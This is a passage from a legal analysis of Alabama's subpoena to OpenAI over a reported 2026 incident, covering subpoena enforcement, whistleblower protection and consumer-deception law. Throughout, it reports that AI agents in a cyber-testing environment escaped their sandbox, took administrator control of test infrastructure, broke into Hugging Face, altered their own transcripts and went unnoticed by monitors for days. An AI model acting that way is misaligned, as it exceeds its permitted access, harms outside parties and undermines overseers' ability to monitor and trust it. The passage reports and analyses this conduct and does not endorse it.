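Finally, the person responsible for compiling the response must swear in an affidavit, a written statement made under oath before a notary, that the search was diligent and complete and that OpenAI withheld nothing except privileged material listed in the log. They must also attach the names of everyone who prepared the response and could testify about it. Lying in an affidavit can lead to prosecution, so the signatory has a strong personal reason to check the work.

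The affidavit is clearly a template, with 2025 already in the date line, and parts of it fit this case badly. The signatory must swear that nobody has concealed, falsified or "by any other means altered" any document in OpenAI's possession. But the agents had altered some of their own transcripts, so nobody at OpenAI could safely sign that sentence without adding an exception. The form also has no provision for withholding documents because a request is too broad. To object on that ground, OpenAI would have to amend the affidavit or first agree with the state on narrower requests.

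### How the announcement differs from the subpoena

Only OpenAI received the subpoena, for the attention of its general counsel, Che Chang. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) incorrectly reported that Marshall had also subpoenaed Altman, after the Office of the Alabama Attorney General named him in the headline of its announcement. The subpoena does cover Altman's company emails, because it defines OpenAI to include its officers, but he does not have to answer in his own name. Florida, by contrast, wants to hold him personally liable in its lawsuit.

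The headline also describes a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach", a phrase that does not appear in the subpoena. "Data breach" usually suggests that someone has obtained personal or confidential information. The agents got some of Hugging Face's internal data, but the published accounts are clearer evidence of a serious intrusion than of a massive loss of personal data. Marshall's lawyers do not cite Alabama's separate law on notifying people of data breaches.

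The subpoena cites only one Alabama statute, section 8-19-9. Its only reference to federal law is to the evidence rule, which helps define a document. Marshall nevertheless announced that he was looking for violations of the Alabama Act "and other consumer protection laws". Section 8-19-9 allows subpoenas only for possible violations of the Alabama Act, so he would need another source of authority, or some link to that Act, to demand records about anything else. He might still find other violations in the documents OpenAI produces.

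### The employees who raised concerns

In request 8, Alabama orders OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing. "Agent" here is a legal term for someone who acts for the company, such as some contractors, not an AI system. The request has no date limit and covers concerns of any seriousness, whether or not they relate to ExploitGym. For each person, OpenAI must give enough information for the state to find their name, telephone number, email address and home or business address.

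A formal complaint to the board would count, but an engineer's routine comment that a test machine needed a stricter firewall might count too. Safety staff raise such concerns as part of their jobs, so the list could be very long, and most people on it might know nothing about the July breach.

Some of the people on the list could be valuable witnesses. If, for example, an engineer had objected to restarting the tests on 7 July and a manager had overruled the objection, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk, and the engineer could explain who made the decision and why. OpenAI might leave such a disagreement out of its public account. The list would also help the state find former employees, who may feel freer to talk.

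Alabama could get much of this evidence without a full list of names. Request 9 covers documents about each concern, though only for people OpenAI identifies under request 8. Request 14 separately covers concerns about missing policies or oversight. The documents would often include their authors' names, but the state could read the warnings first and then ask about the people whose warnings mattered.

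The main danger for employees is that OpenAI has to compile the list. Managers will already know which staff raised concerns with them, but perhaps nobody at the company has all the names in one place. A manager could use the list when deciding whom to promote or dismiss, or to guess who had spoken to Reuters. Even if OpenAI never misused it, employees might hesitate before raising another concern.

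Anonymous complaints create a further difficulty. OpenAI's page on its *Raising Concerns Policy* describes an Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024, that employees can use anonymously. Alabama's instructions require OpenAI, if it does not know an answer, to identify whoever does. Read literally, this means OpenAI might have to name a hotline operator or colleague who knows the employee's identity. It would be better for OpenAI to produce the complaint and state that its author is anonymous.

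#### Protection against retaliation

Marshall's subpoena does not repeat the demand for whistleblower protection that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories made in their letter. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so many of its employees would look to California law for protection.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bans retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. They can report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to deal with it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An employee who reported a suspected violation to Alabama would probably be protected, but one who had only told a manager that a test seemed unwise might not be.

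In 2025, California added a second protection, for employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful models. *California § 1107.1* (2025) protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken the law. The danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An autonomous cyberattack can qualify, but a warning about a leaky test network might not.

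This newer protection covers reports to federal authorities, certain people inside the company, and "the Attorney General", which in a California statute normally means California's. An employee who spoke to Alabama's investigators would therefore probably have to rely on section 1102.5.

If an employee sues under the 2025 law and shows that their report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Government fines, at up to $10,000 per violation, are much less of a deterrent. Contractors are in a weaker position than employees because California's whistleblower laws generally protect only employees. Some contractors could still fall within request 8 as OpenAI's agents, so the company might have to name people who would have little protection if it ended their contracts.

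OpenAI's policy bans retaliation and recognises employees' right to contact government agencies. But AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that employees usually cannot enforce internal policies in court. It also cites research in which people who had reported concerns internally accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This suggests that those on Alabama's list would be the kind of people who most often bring such cases. It does not prove that internal reporting is riskier than going to the government, since most people may try their employer first.

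U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026.

#### Keeping the names confidential

Laws against retaliation do not necessarily keep a whistleblower's name secret. Neither section 8-19-9 nor the Alabama Act's enforcement section, in the Code of Alabama's *Enforcement* (2023), contains a confidentiality rule for records that the attorney general obtains. Alabama's courts have recognised exceptions to the public-records law for sensitive personnel records and information that officials receive in confidence. These would probably cover the list, but the state has not specifically promised employees confidentiality. Alabama's formatting instructions forbid OpenAI from stamping anything on a page image except a reference number and a notice of redaction, which seems to rule out the usual "confidential" label.

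Alabama could reduce the risk to employees without losing much evidence. It could limit request 8 to serious concerns about containment and monitoring in the months before the breach, and agree in writing to keep the names confidential. OpenAI's outside lawyers could compile the list without showing it to managers. The state could also invite employees to contact it directly, so OpenAI would not have to learn who they were.

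## Whether OpenAI must comply, and what it has supplied

The law requires OpenAI to answer Alabama's subpoena, but OpenAI faces no penalty for withholding records unless a court orders it to produce them. Alabama does not appear to have asked for such an order. If it did, a judge would probably enforce most of the requests about the breach and narrow those that cover OpenAI's whole history.

### What section 8-19-9 requires

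Section 8-19-9 is four sentences long. The legislature passed it in 1981, and the current text in Counsel Stack's *Alabama § 8-19-9* (2026) lists no later amendment.

Alabama's attorney general needs only a possible violation of the Alabama Act to issue a subpoena, and he does not have to tell the company what he suspects. Other states require more. The Arizona State Legislature's *Powers of attorney general* requires the attorney general to have "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has broken the consumer-fraud law or is about to.

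Marshall does not seem to need a customer complaint to investigate. The Alabama Act's enforcement section, in Justia's *Code of Alabama Section 8-19-4* (2023), mostly describes investigations that begin with a complaint, so OpenAI could argue that he needs one before he can use his powers. But section 8-19-9 covers "any investigation or inquiry" into possible violations, which is hard to limit to those that begin with a complaint.

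The Alabama legislature did not set out a procedure for objecting to this kind of subpoena. OpenAI can send its objections to the attorney general's office and try to negotiate. If that fails, it can wait for the state to go to court, then argue that it has a "lawful excuse" for not complying, a term that section 8-19-9 does not define. It might also ask an Alabama court to cancel or narrow the subpoena before then, but it is unclear which rules would govern that request.

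Waiting to object is riskier in some other states. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Recent Decisions on CID Enforcement* (2024) describes a Massachusetts case in which a supplier of protective gear sent a letter refusing the attorney general's demand but did not ask a court to set it aside, as state law allowed. The court held that the supplier had therefore lost its right to argue that Massachusetts had no power over it. Alabama has no equivalent procedure, but OpenAI's lawyers would still be wise to put every objection in writing early.

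This kind of subpoena is "non-self-executing", meaning that only a court can punish a recipient for ignoring it, and only after ordering the recipient to comply. The Alabama Attorney General's Office ends its demands with "YOU ARE HEREBY COMMANDED" but, as The Next Web points out, does not mention contempt or any other penalty.

Alabama can issue these subpoenas only until it sues and ordinary discovery begins, so it has good reason to collect what it can before then.

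### The Morton Salt test

American courts usually judge investigative subpoenas by a test from *United States v. Morton Salt*, a 1950 Supreme Court case. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection and competition agency, had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and later demanded detailed reports to check that they had obeyed. Morton Salt and another producer objected, and the Court sided with the Commission.

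The Court held that a demand for a company's records is generally lawful if the agency has legal authority for the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need to show that anyone has probably broken the law. The justices compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

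The test reflects the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches, so Alabama's courts cannot give companies less protection, though they could give more under state law. No prominent Alabama decision seems to have applied the test to section 8-19-9, so any prediction of how strictly a judge in Montgomery would read it must rely partly on cases from elsewhere.

Most of those cases favour the state. When New York's attorney general investigated meat prices during the pandemic, Tyson Foods tried to cancel a subpoena. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, an appeals court refused because Tyson had not shown that the documents were "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry". Few requests in Alabama's subpoena would fail such a lenient test.

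Companies have blocked investigations when the law being enforced plainly did not cover what they had done. The most relevant example is *Major League Baseball v. Crist* (2003), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers both Florida and Alabama. Florida's attorney general had used his power to investigate antitrust violations to demand records about a plan to eliminate two baseball teams, but professional baseball has long been exempt from antitrust law. The court blocked the investigation, holding that the Fourth Amendment and Florida law do not allow baseless "fishing expeditions".

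OpenAI could argue that the Alabama Act likewise does not cover the internal testing of an unreleased model. This argument is weaker than baseball's in *Crist*, where the judges thought the exemption so clear that no further facts could matter. Alabama's possible case depends heavily on facts, including what OpenAI told its customers about safety, so a judge would probably let the state gather them before deciding whether the law applies.

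The National Association of Attorneys General reports that a Michigan appeals court also stopped an investigation of the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin prices. Michigan's consumer law exempts conduct that a regulator has specifically authorised, and the court held that this covered Lilly's sale of insulin. The state's supreme court later agreed to hear an appeal. A similar provision in Alabama's enforcement section is much narrower. It protects "good faith compliance" with a law or regulation, and no law seems to have required OpenAI to run ExploitGym.

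Alabama's subpoena does not identify any statement or practice that may have been unlawful, which makes the relevance of its requests harder to judge. Florida's demands in the baseball case named the suspected antitrust violations and the plan to eliminate teams, which helped the judges see that the investigation had no legal basis. Alabama's omission gives OpenAI less to challenge, but it would also leave a judge with little to measure the requests against, so the state would probably have to explain its theory in court.

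### How three of the requests would fare

Request 2, which covers all documents relating to the breach or the tests that led to it, would probably survive a challenge. Its subject is definite because the state's lawyers tied it to two published accounts, and the records are clearly relevant to how OpenAI protected its tests and whether its public statements were accurate.

The difficulty is the number of records requested. The lawyers define "relating to" as "relevant in any way", directly or indirectly, and they count every draft of a document as a separate document. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests, and each left its own records. A judge might let OpenAI start with its internal reports, staff messages and the logs of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and produce the other records only if the state showed it needed them.

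Request 8, which seeks the names of everyone who has ever raised a safety or security concern about any model testing, is the most open to challenge of the three. Warnings about the isolated test environment would be relevant, but many other concerns would not, and "any concern" is not very definite. The request would also require OpenAI to create a list of names, which section 8-19-9 may not allow.

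A judge would be more likely to narrow this request than to strike it out. In a Pennsylvania case that the National Association of Attorneys General describes, a home-improvement company objected when the attorney general looked for violations beyond those in his complaint. The court allowed the search but limited it to the five years before he sued. Unlike Marshall, he had already filed his case, but an Alabama judge could set a similar limit.

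Request 12 covers documents on any other incident in which an OpenAI model entered a computer, network or account without permission, and it also has no time limit. It is more clearly relevant than request 8 because earlier break-ins would help show whether OpenAI should have expected the one in July.

Request 12 is too broad because it sets no threshold of seriousness. It would cover an agent that opened a folder on its own test machine without permission as well as one that broke into another company. OpenAI might have a great many such trivial cases, and might never have recorded most of them as incidents. If the state limited the request to models that got out of their assigned environment or into someone else's account, the state would lose little of value and OpenAI would find the request much harder to resist.

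### Objections OpenAI could raise

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly objected to the subpoena, though it may have done so privately. These objections are therefore possibilities.

#### Breadth

Alabama's subpoena made sixteen requests, fewer than some companies have faced. In 2014 Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, sent Google a 79-page subpoena with 69 written questions and 141 requests for documents, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Google v. Hood* (2016). Even so, a single request for "all documents" on a subject may take months to answer.

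To persuade a judge that the requests are too burdensome, OpenAI would need to estimate how many records each one covers and what a search would cost. Google's executives gave sworn statements that answering Hood would be "incredibly burdensome", and the judges observed that many of his requests had no time limit. They decided the case on other grounds, without ruling on whether the subpoena was too broad. A successful objection of this kind usually shortens the list of requests and rarely excuses a company from answering altogether.

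#### Trade secrets and security

Some of the records, such as details of how OpenAI trained the internal research model, would be valuable to its competitors. The agents' logs would be useful to criminals because they contain working attacks on real software. Section 8-19-9 has no exception for either kind of record. Courts do not usually treat trade secrecy as a complete excuse for withholding records, but they often limit who may see the material and how those people must store it.

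OpenAI would have a strong case for such limits. The Alabama Attorney General's Office instructs it to deliver records on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive, with any passwords needed to open them. If a database runs on OpenAI's own software, the company must also supply the "keys and instructions" needed to review it. The instructions let OpenAI black out privileged passages, but not trade secrets or the details of an unpatched software flaw. The two sides could resolve most of these problems by agreement, for instance by having the state's experts inspect the most sensitive files on OpenAI's premises.

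#### Privilege

Legal privilege is OpenAI's strongest objection but also its narrowest, because it protects only particular documents and does not excuse the company from searching for the rest.

The constitutional privilege against self-incrimination would not help OpenAI because it belongs only to individuals. A New Jersey court recently confirmed this when a grocery business tried to resist a subpoena, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

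#### Alabama's power over a California company

A state court can generally give orders to an out-of-state company only if the company has a sufficient connection with the state. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so Alabama would have to rely on the company's activity in Alabama and a link between that activity and the investigation.

The Next Web sees this as the obvious way for OpenAI to resist, since none of the sixteen requests mentions Alabama or its residents. The breach also has little to do with Alabama, because OpenAI ran the tests on its own research systems and the agents attacked a company based outside the state. If Marshall were investigating only how OpenAI contained its agents, a judge might reasonably ask why this was Alabama's business.

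But OpenAI offers ChatGPT to people in Alabama, many of whom presumably pay for it. If the investigation concerns whether OpenAI misled those customers about its safety practices, the connection is much closer, and the July records would help show whether its statements were true. This is probably enough for a court to enforce at least part of the subpoena.

OpenAI could also challenge how the state delivered the subpoena. Section 8-19-9 requires the state to deliver subpoenas under the "appropriate" Alabama court rules, and Marshall's office sent this one to San Francisco by certified mail. Subpoenas in ordinary lawsuits generally have force only within the state, so OpenAI might argue that the mailing was not enough. The state could probably fix any mistake by delivering the subpoena again, for example to a representative OpenAI has appointed to receive legal papers in Alabama.

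If OpenAI refused to obey an Alabama court, the state might have to ask a California court for help. California has a simplified procedure for enforcing subpoenas from other states, but it covers only those issued under a court's authority, so Marshall would probably need an order from an Alabama judge before using it.

### Whether OpenAI could sue first

OpenAI could ask a federal court to block the subpoena before Alabama acts. Google tried this against Hood, who was investigating whether the company did enough to keep illegal material, such as sales of prescription drugs and pirated films, out of its services. Google argued that federal law and the Constitution protected it, and a district judge in Mississippi barred Hood from enforcing his subpoena.

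In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, reversed that decision. The judges held that the dispute was not yet "ripe", meaning ready for a court to decide. Google faced no real consequence for refusing unless Hood went to a state court, where it could raise all its objections. The judges added that federal courts should be especially reluctant to interfere when a state court can hear the same arguments.

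The reasoning closely fits OpenAI's situation, because Alabama's attorney general must also ask a court to enforce his subpoena. But Alabama is not in the Fifth Circuit, so the ruling is only persuasive there. In the baseball case, the Eleventh Circuit ruled for teams that had gone straight to federal court, although Florida law gave them a way to object in state court.

The defeat also did Google little harm. Techdirt's *Mississippi Attorney General Jim Hood Withdraws Google Subpoena* (2016) reported that Hood withdrew the subpoena within weeks of the court's first ruling in April 2016. A company with enough money and patience can sometimes litigate until a subpoena is withdrawn, without proving that it is unlawful.

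#### The First Choice ruling

The US Supreme Court made early challenges somewhat easier in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded records from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious charity that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. He wanted the names, addresses, telephone numbers and workplaces of many of its donors. First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that the demand violated the First Amendment by discouraging people from supporting the charity. Lower courts dismissed the case because no court had yet ordered First Choice to hand anything over.

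The justices unanimously disagreed. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* (2026), they compared the subpoena to a sword of Damocles because the threat alone could frighten donors away. First Choice had therefore already suffered an injury that a federal court could consider. The justices drew on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Court stopped an earlier Alabama attorney general from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members.

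First Choice won the right to sue, but the justices did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. They sent the case back to the appeals court.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding calls it a "potentially powerful tool" for companies that receive subpoenas. In *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* (2026), another firm, Sidley, describes the ruling as narrow because it depended on a First Amendment injury that the charity was already suffering. Sidley thinks that the reasoning might extend to other constitutional rights, but that a company would still need to show similar immediate harm.

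Sidley's narrower reading seems more useful for predicting OpenAI's chances. Most of Alabama's requests are for business records, and the cost of searching for them is not a First Amendment injury. Request 8 comes closest to the donor list, since employees might stop raising concerns if they expected OpenAI to give their names to the government. But a company's employees have not joined together to promote a cause the way a charity's donors have. New Jersey also warned First Choice about contempt and other penalties, and Alabama gave OpenAI no such warning. OpenAI could sue in federal court over request 8, but it could probably get the same protection more cheaply by negotiating.

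### What OpenAI has supplied

Robertson discussed the investigation on the CBS News programme *The Takeout* two days after the 14 September deadline. "We've been in contact with OpenAI, certainly hadn't received everything that we sought," she said, according to Knowles.

Her answer does not make clear how much of the material, if any, OpenAI had supplied. She did not accuse the company of defying the subpoena or say whether the state had extended the deadline. Alabama may at least have received the technical report that OpenAI had promised to officials, though that report is public.

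Partial compliance after a deadline is common and does not by itself show bad faith. Google and Hood agreed to extend the deadline for his much longer subpoena to January 2015, and Google meanwhile voluntarily shared about 100,000 pages. It still objected to much of what he wanted and sued when he refused to narrow his requests. OpenAI could similarly supply the easier records while negotiating over employees' names, trade secrets and older incidents.

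Robertson also described what she wanted more simply than the subpoena does. She hoped OpenAI would be honest about what it did wrong and what did not work. She said the state would decide on further legal action after learning what happened, why, and how the company intended to fix it. OpenAI could answer much of this without producing every document about every test it has ever run, which suggests a compromise is possible. But she was clearly distrustful. When asked about technology executives who call for regulation of AI, she replied, "In Alabama, we call that CYA", slang for protecting oneself from blame.

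As of early December 2026, neither side appears to have announced a complete production, an extension, a court filing or a settlement. Any of these except a court filing could have happened privately, so the lack of news is weak evidence that nothing has happened. It does suggest that the two sides are not openly fighting over enforcement.

### The change of attorney general

Robertson will soon have the final decision on how hard to press. She defeated the Democrat Jeff McLaughlin in the election, Blevins reports. The new term begins on 18 January 2027, because Alabama's constitution sets the start as the first Monday after the second Tuesday in January.

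The subpoena should remain in force, because Marshall issued it as attorney general and the office's powers pass to his successor. CBS described Robertson in September as already leading the investigation, so she knows the matter well. She told CBS that attorneys general have "a lot more agile" tools than Congress, so she seems unlikely to leave the matter to the federal government.

She could ask a court to enforce the subpoena, drop some requests in return for quick answers to the others, or sue with the evidence she already has. Going to court to enforce the subpoena would carry some risk, because a judge might question Alabama's connection to the breach and the state would have to explain publicly which violation it suspects. She would have a better chance of winning if she narrowed the requests and clearly explained how each relates to OpenAI's customers in Alabama, and she would probably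 get the most useful records sooner.

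## Deception: whether OpenAI misled consumers about safety

Deception is the most natural claim under a deceptive-practices law, but it would be difficult to prove on the public record. Alabama would have to show that OpenAI misled consumers about its safeguards, either by saying something false or by omitting something they needed to know. As of early December 2026, the state had not publicly identified a deceptive statement.

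In its subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's Office quotes OpenAI only to identify the records it wants. Alabama Daily News reports that the state is investigating OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products", a complaint about carelessness. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT, by contrast, alleges deception. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

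Alabama's lawyers may be waiting to read OpenAI's records before they commit to a deception claim. For now, the best way to judge such a claim is by what OpenAI published before the breach.

### How section 8-19-5 works

*Section 8-19-5* of the Code of Alabama (2022) lists 27 unlawful practices, which form the core of the Alabama Act. The first 26 are specific, and many are familiar kinds of cheating, such as winding back a car's odometer, running a pyramid scheme or falsely announcing a closing-down sale.

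Two of the specific clauses could cover claims about AI safety. Clause 5 bans sellers from claiming that goods or services have characteristics, benefits or qualities that they lack. Clause 7 bans them from claiming that goods or services are of a particular standard or quality when they are of another. If OpenAI had advertised that ChatGPT refused every request for help with hacking when it did not, clause 5 would fit well. The security of a laboratory test is harder to describe as a quality of ChatGPT.

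Alabama would therefore probably rely on clause 27, the catch-all clause, which bans "any other unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive act or practice" in trade or commerce. Under this clause, Alabama could challenge a misleading statement about OpenAI's testing without showing that the statement described a product. The word "unconscionable" may also cover poor safeguards even if OpenAI made no misleading statement, but that is a separate theory.

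OpenAI could argue for a narrower reading. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, and most of the items here are ways of cheating a buyer. But some are not. Clause 24, for example, bans the sale of cigarettes that do not comply with federal law, even if the buyer knows what they are. The argument would probably not protect a company that had made a plainly false safety promise.

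The catch-all clause does not contain the word "knowingly". The legislature used that word in clauses 12 and 13, on damaged goods and unnecessary repairs, and used "intentionally" in clause 21, on warranties. This suggests that it deliberately left a knowledge requirement out of clauses 5, 7 and 27. But some Alabama judges have considered what a seller knew, so OpenAI could argue that the state must prove knowledge.

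### The federal test for deception

Section 8-19-5 does not define "deceptive". The Code of Alabama's *§ 8-19-6* (2026) directs courts to give "due consideration and great weight", where applicable, to federal interpretations of section 5(a)(1) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. That provision, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce.

Under the "great weight" standard, an Alabama judge could disagree with the FTC but would need a good reason. The chapter *Alabama*, from a legal treatise, describes the state's courts as having to interpret the act consistently with federal law, which is slightly stronger than the act's text.

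The FTC set out its test in a policy statement in 1983, and federal courts, including the Eleventh Circuit, use much the same one. A practice is deceptive if:

- there is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers;
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
- the representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product.

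The FTC considers the overall impression a company creates, so a literally true sentence can still be deceptive. It presumes that express claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims and omissions about safety. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that any particular customer lost money, so an honest mistake can be a deceptive practice.

### The argument Alabama would have to make

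A deception case against OpenAI would need four premises:

1. OpenAI told consumers something about its safeguards.
2. The statement was false, or OpenAI left out a material fact that made it misleading.
3. Reasonable consumers would probably have been misled about something that mattered to their choices.
4. OpenAI made the statement in trade or commerce.

If all four premises are true of the same statement, OpenAI engaged in a deceptive practice. Finding such a statement is difficult. Customers can most easily understand OpenAI's broadest promises, but those are also the hardest to prove false. Its more specific claims about testing are in technical documents that few customers read. The fourth premise depends on how the Alabama Act defines trade and commerce, which is a separate dispute.

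Three documents contain most of the relevant statements. The 15 April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company says it complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. It is undated but seems to have been online before the breach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a safety report on the family of models that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model involved in the breach. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, the day after its agents reached the internet and two days before they attacked Hugging Face.

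OpenAI could argue that it wrote these documents for regulators and researchers. That argument is fairly good for the *Frontier Governance Framework* but weaker for a system card that accompanied a product launch. Few people read system cards, but few read privacy policies either, and the FTC has often treated false statements in privacy policies as deceptive. Alabama could probably establish the first premise, at least for the system card.

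### A vague promise of safe AI

In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes, "We build for safety at every step." A critic could contrast that sentence with the events of July, but a court would probably dismiss it as puffery, meaning general boasting that reasonable people do not treat as a factual claim. Alabama's ban on telephone fraud, in clause 25 of section 8-19-5, excludes puffery. The catch-all clause has no such exclusion, but federal courts apply the same principle to deception generally.

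OpenAI's main safety commitment is only slightly more precise. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises that before it deploys a system with "High" capability, the lower of its two danger levels, it will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's own staff and leaders decide what is sufficient. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague" and argues that nobody can assess the company's security from principles like these. The criticism is fair, but the vagueness would help OpenAI in court, because a promise that outsiders cannot check is hard to prove false.

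The definition of severe harm is an even bigger obstacle. In a footnote to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Hugging Face breach was serious, but nothing published about it suggests harm close to that scale, so OpenAI could have failed badly in July without breaking this promise.

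General language can still lead to a deception claim. In 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, a router maker, over advertisements that used phrases such as "advanced network security", alleging that the company had failed to protect its routers against well-known and easily preventable flaws. A federal judge let the claim about the router advertisements proceed, and D-Link later settled. The phrase was vague, but it described a feature of a product customers were buying, and the FTC could point to particular flaws that contradicted it.

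The system card comes closest to a promise of safety where OpenAI calls the safeguards for the GPT-5.6 launch "our most robust yet". Alabama could test that claim by comparing them with the safeguards on earlier models. The breach provides little evidence about the claim because OpenAI had turned off the main launch safeguards for the July tests. OpenAI also reported in the system card that the UK's AI Security Institute had found ways around the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. A customer who read past the introduction would have learned that the safeguards could be bypassed.

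### A specific claim that tests are isolated

Alabama would have a much stronger case if OpenAI had told customers that its models could not reach the internet during tests, because that claim would be specific and the events of July would contradict it.

OpenAI's wording in the *Frontier Governance Framework* was more careful: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software, and egress is outgoing network traffic. The sentence appears in a table of security measures, in a row about threats from employees and contractors, so OpenAI was not specifically describing how it contains agents, though the wording is broad enough to cover them.

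The sentence was probably literally true of the July tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in sandboxes and escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. "Restricted" does not mean "impossible", and "by default" implies there may be exceptions. Alabama would have to argue that the sentence still gave a false overall impression because a reasonable reader would assume the restrictions worked.

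The FTC's 2020 case against Zoom helps show how strong that argument is. The FTC accused Zoom of falsely advertising end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from reading customers' meetings. Zoom had kept keys that could give it access. It lacked the protection it had promised, whereas OpenAI's isolation existed but failed. The FTC has also said repeatedly that a breach does not by itself prove that a company broke the law, since no security is perfect.

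The FTC's 2017 case against Uber is more useful to Alabama. After reports that employees had misused customers' travel records, Uber announced that it closely monitored access to them. The FTC alleged that Uber had built an automated monitoring system but stopped using it within a year. The FTC treated Uber's promise as deceptive even though it concerned internal practices that customers could not see. Like Zoom, Uber settled, so the case shows what the FTC thought was enough to support a deception claim, but no judge ruled on it.

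OpenAI has made similar promises about monitoring. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI's environments "are continuously monitored". The *Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI "will require" practices for High capability models including isolated workloads and continuous monitoring of security logs, with staff on call at all hours. GPT-5.6 Sol counted as a High capability model in cybersecurity. "Will require" sounds like a commitment, though OpenAI would reply that these practices appear in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards.

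The public record does not clearly show that OpenAI broke its promise of continuous monitoring. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. On-call staff investigated, linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. That was poor judgement, at least in hindsight, but staff were monitoring. OpenAI's failure to notice the escape for eleven days in July is harder to reconcile with "continuously monitored", although promising to monitor does not mean promising to notice everything.

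One of Reuters' sources alleged that monitoring systems had become disconnected during earlier tests. If OpenAI's records showed that staff knew about such gaps and left them open while the company advertised continuous monitoring, the case would closely resemble Uber's. Such records would probably be the most valuable evidence Alabama could find for a deception claim.

#### Two claims that look worse in hindsight

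OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, Terra, had been unable in tests to carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" (well-defended systems). Within days, agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

The earlier claim is probably not deceptive, because it describes the results of particular tests. The internal research model carried out most of the breach, and the GPT-5.6 agent that ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers was reproducing a method another agent had already used. OpenAI also reported in the card that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts. But when OpenAI added material to the online card on 3 August, it left the claim about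 hardened targets in place. A short note about the breach would have made the card more accurate.

In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment". Of its claims about isolation, this is the easiest to quote but one of the least useful to Alabama, because OpenAI made it after the breach, in a post explaining how the models had got out. It could not have misled anyone before then and was unlikely to mislead a careful reader afterwards.

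### Silence about a known containment failure

When OpenAI published the system card on 9 July, some of its staff already knew that agents had defeated the company's containment. According to the technical report, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission around 26 May, and on 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They told Artifactory's developer about the flaw the next day, before the tests restarted on 7 July. OpenAI mentioned none of this in the card.

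Whether that silence was deceptive depends partly on what else OpenAI told its customers. The FTC distinguishes half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a fact, from pure omissions, in which a company says nothing on the subject. Half-truths can be deceptive, but pure omissions usually are not, because people hold many mistaken beliefs about products and sellers cannot correct them all.

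The leading example is *International Harvester* (1984). The company made tractors that could, in rare cases, spray burning fuel at a driver who loosened the fuel cap, and it failed to warn farmers effectively. The FTC found that this was not deceptive, because the company had not made a misleading claim about the danger and the tractors were reasonably fit for use, but it did find the failure to warn unfair. The FTC did not treat silence about a danger to the product's own users as deception, so OpenAI's silence about a laboratory failure looks hard to challenge as deceptive on its own.

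Alabama would therefore need to present the system card as a half-truth, and it has some evidence for this. In the card, OpenAI describes ExploitGym, reports the GPT-5.6 models' scores on it, and lists "egress controls, and monitoring" among its security measures. It also discloses a smaller incident in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during an impossible task set by the AI Security Institute, ran code on an outside service using credentials it had found or been given, which set off a security alert at the institute. A reader might reasonably suppose that OpenAI would also have mentioned agents taking over part of its own test infrastructure.

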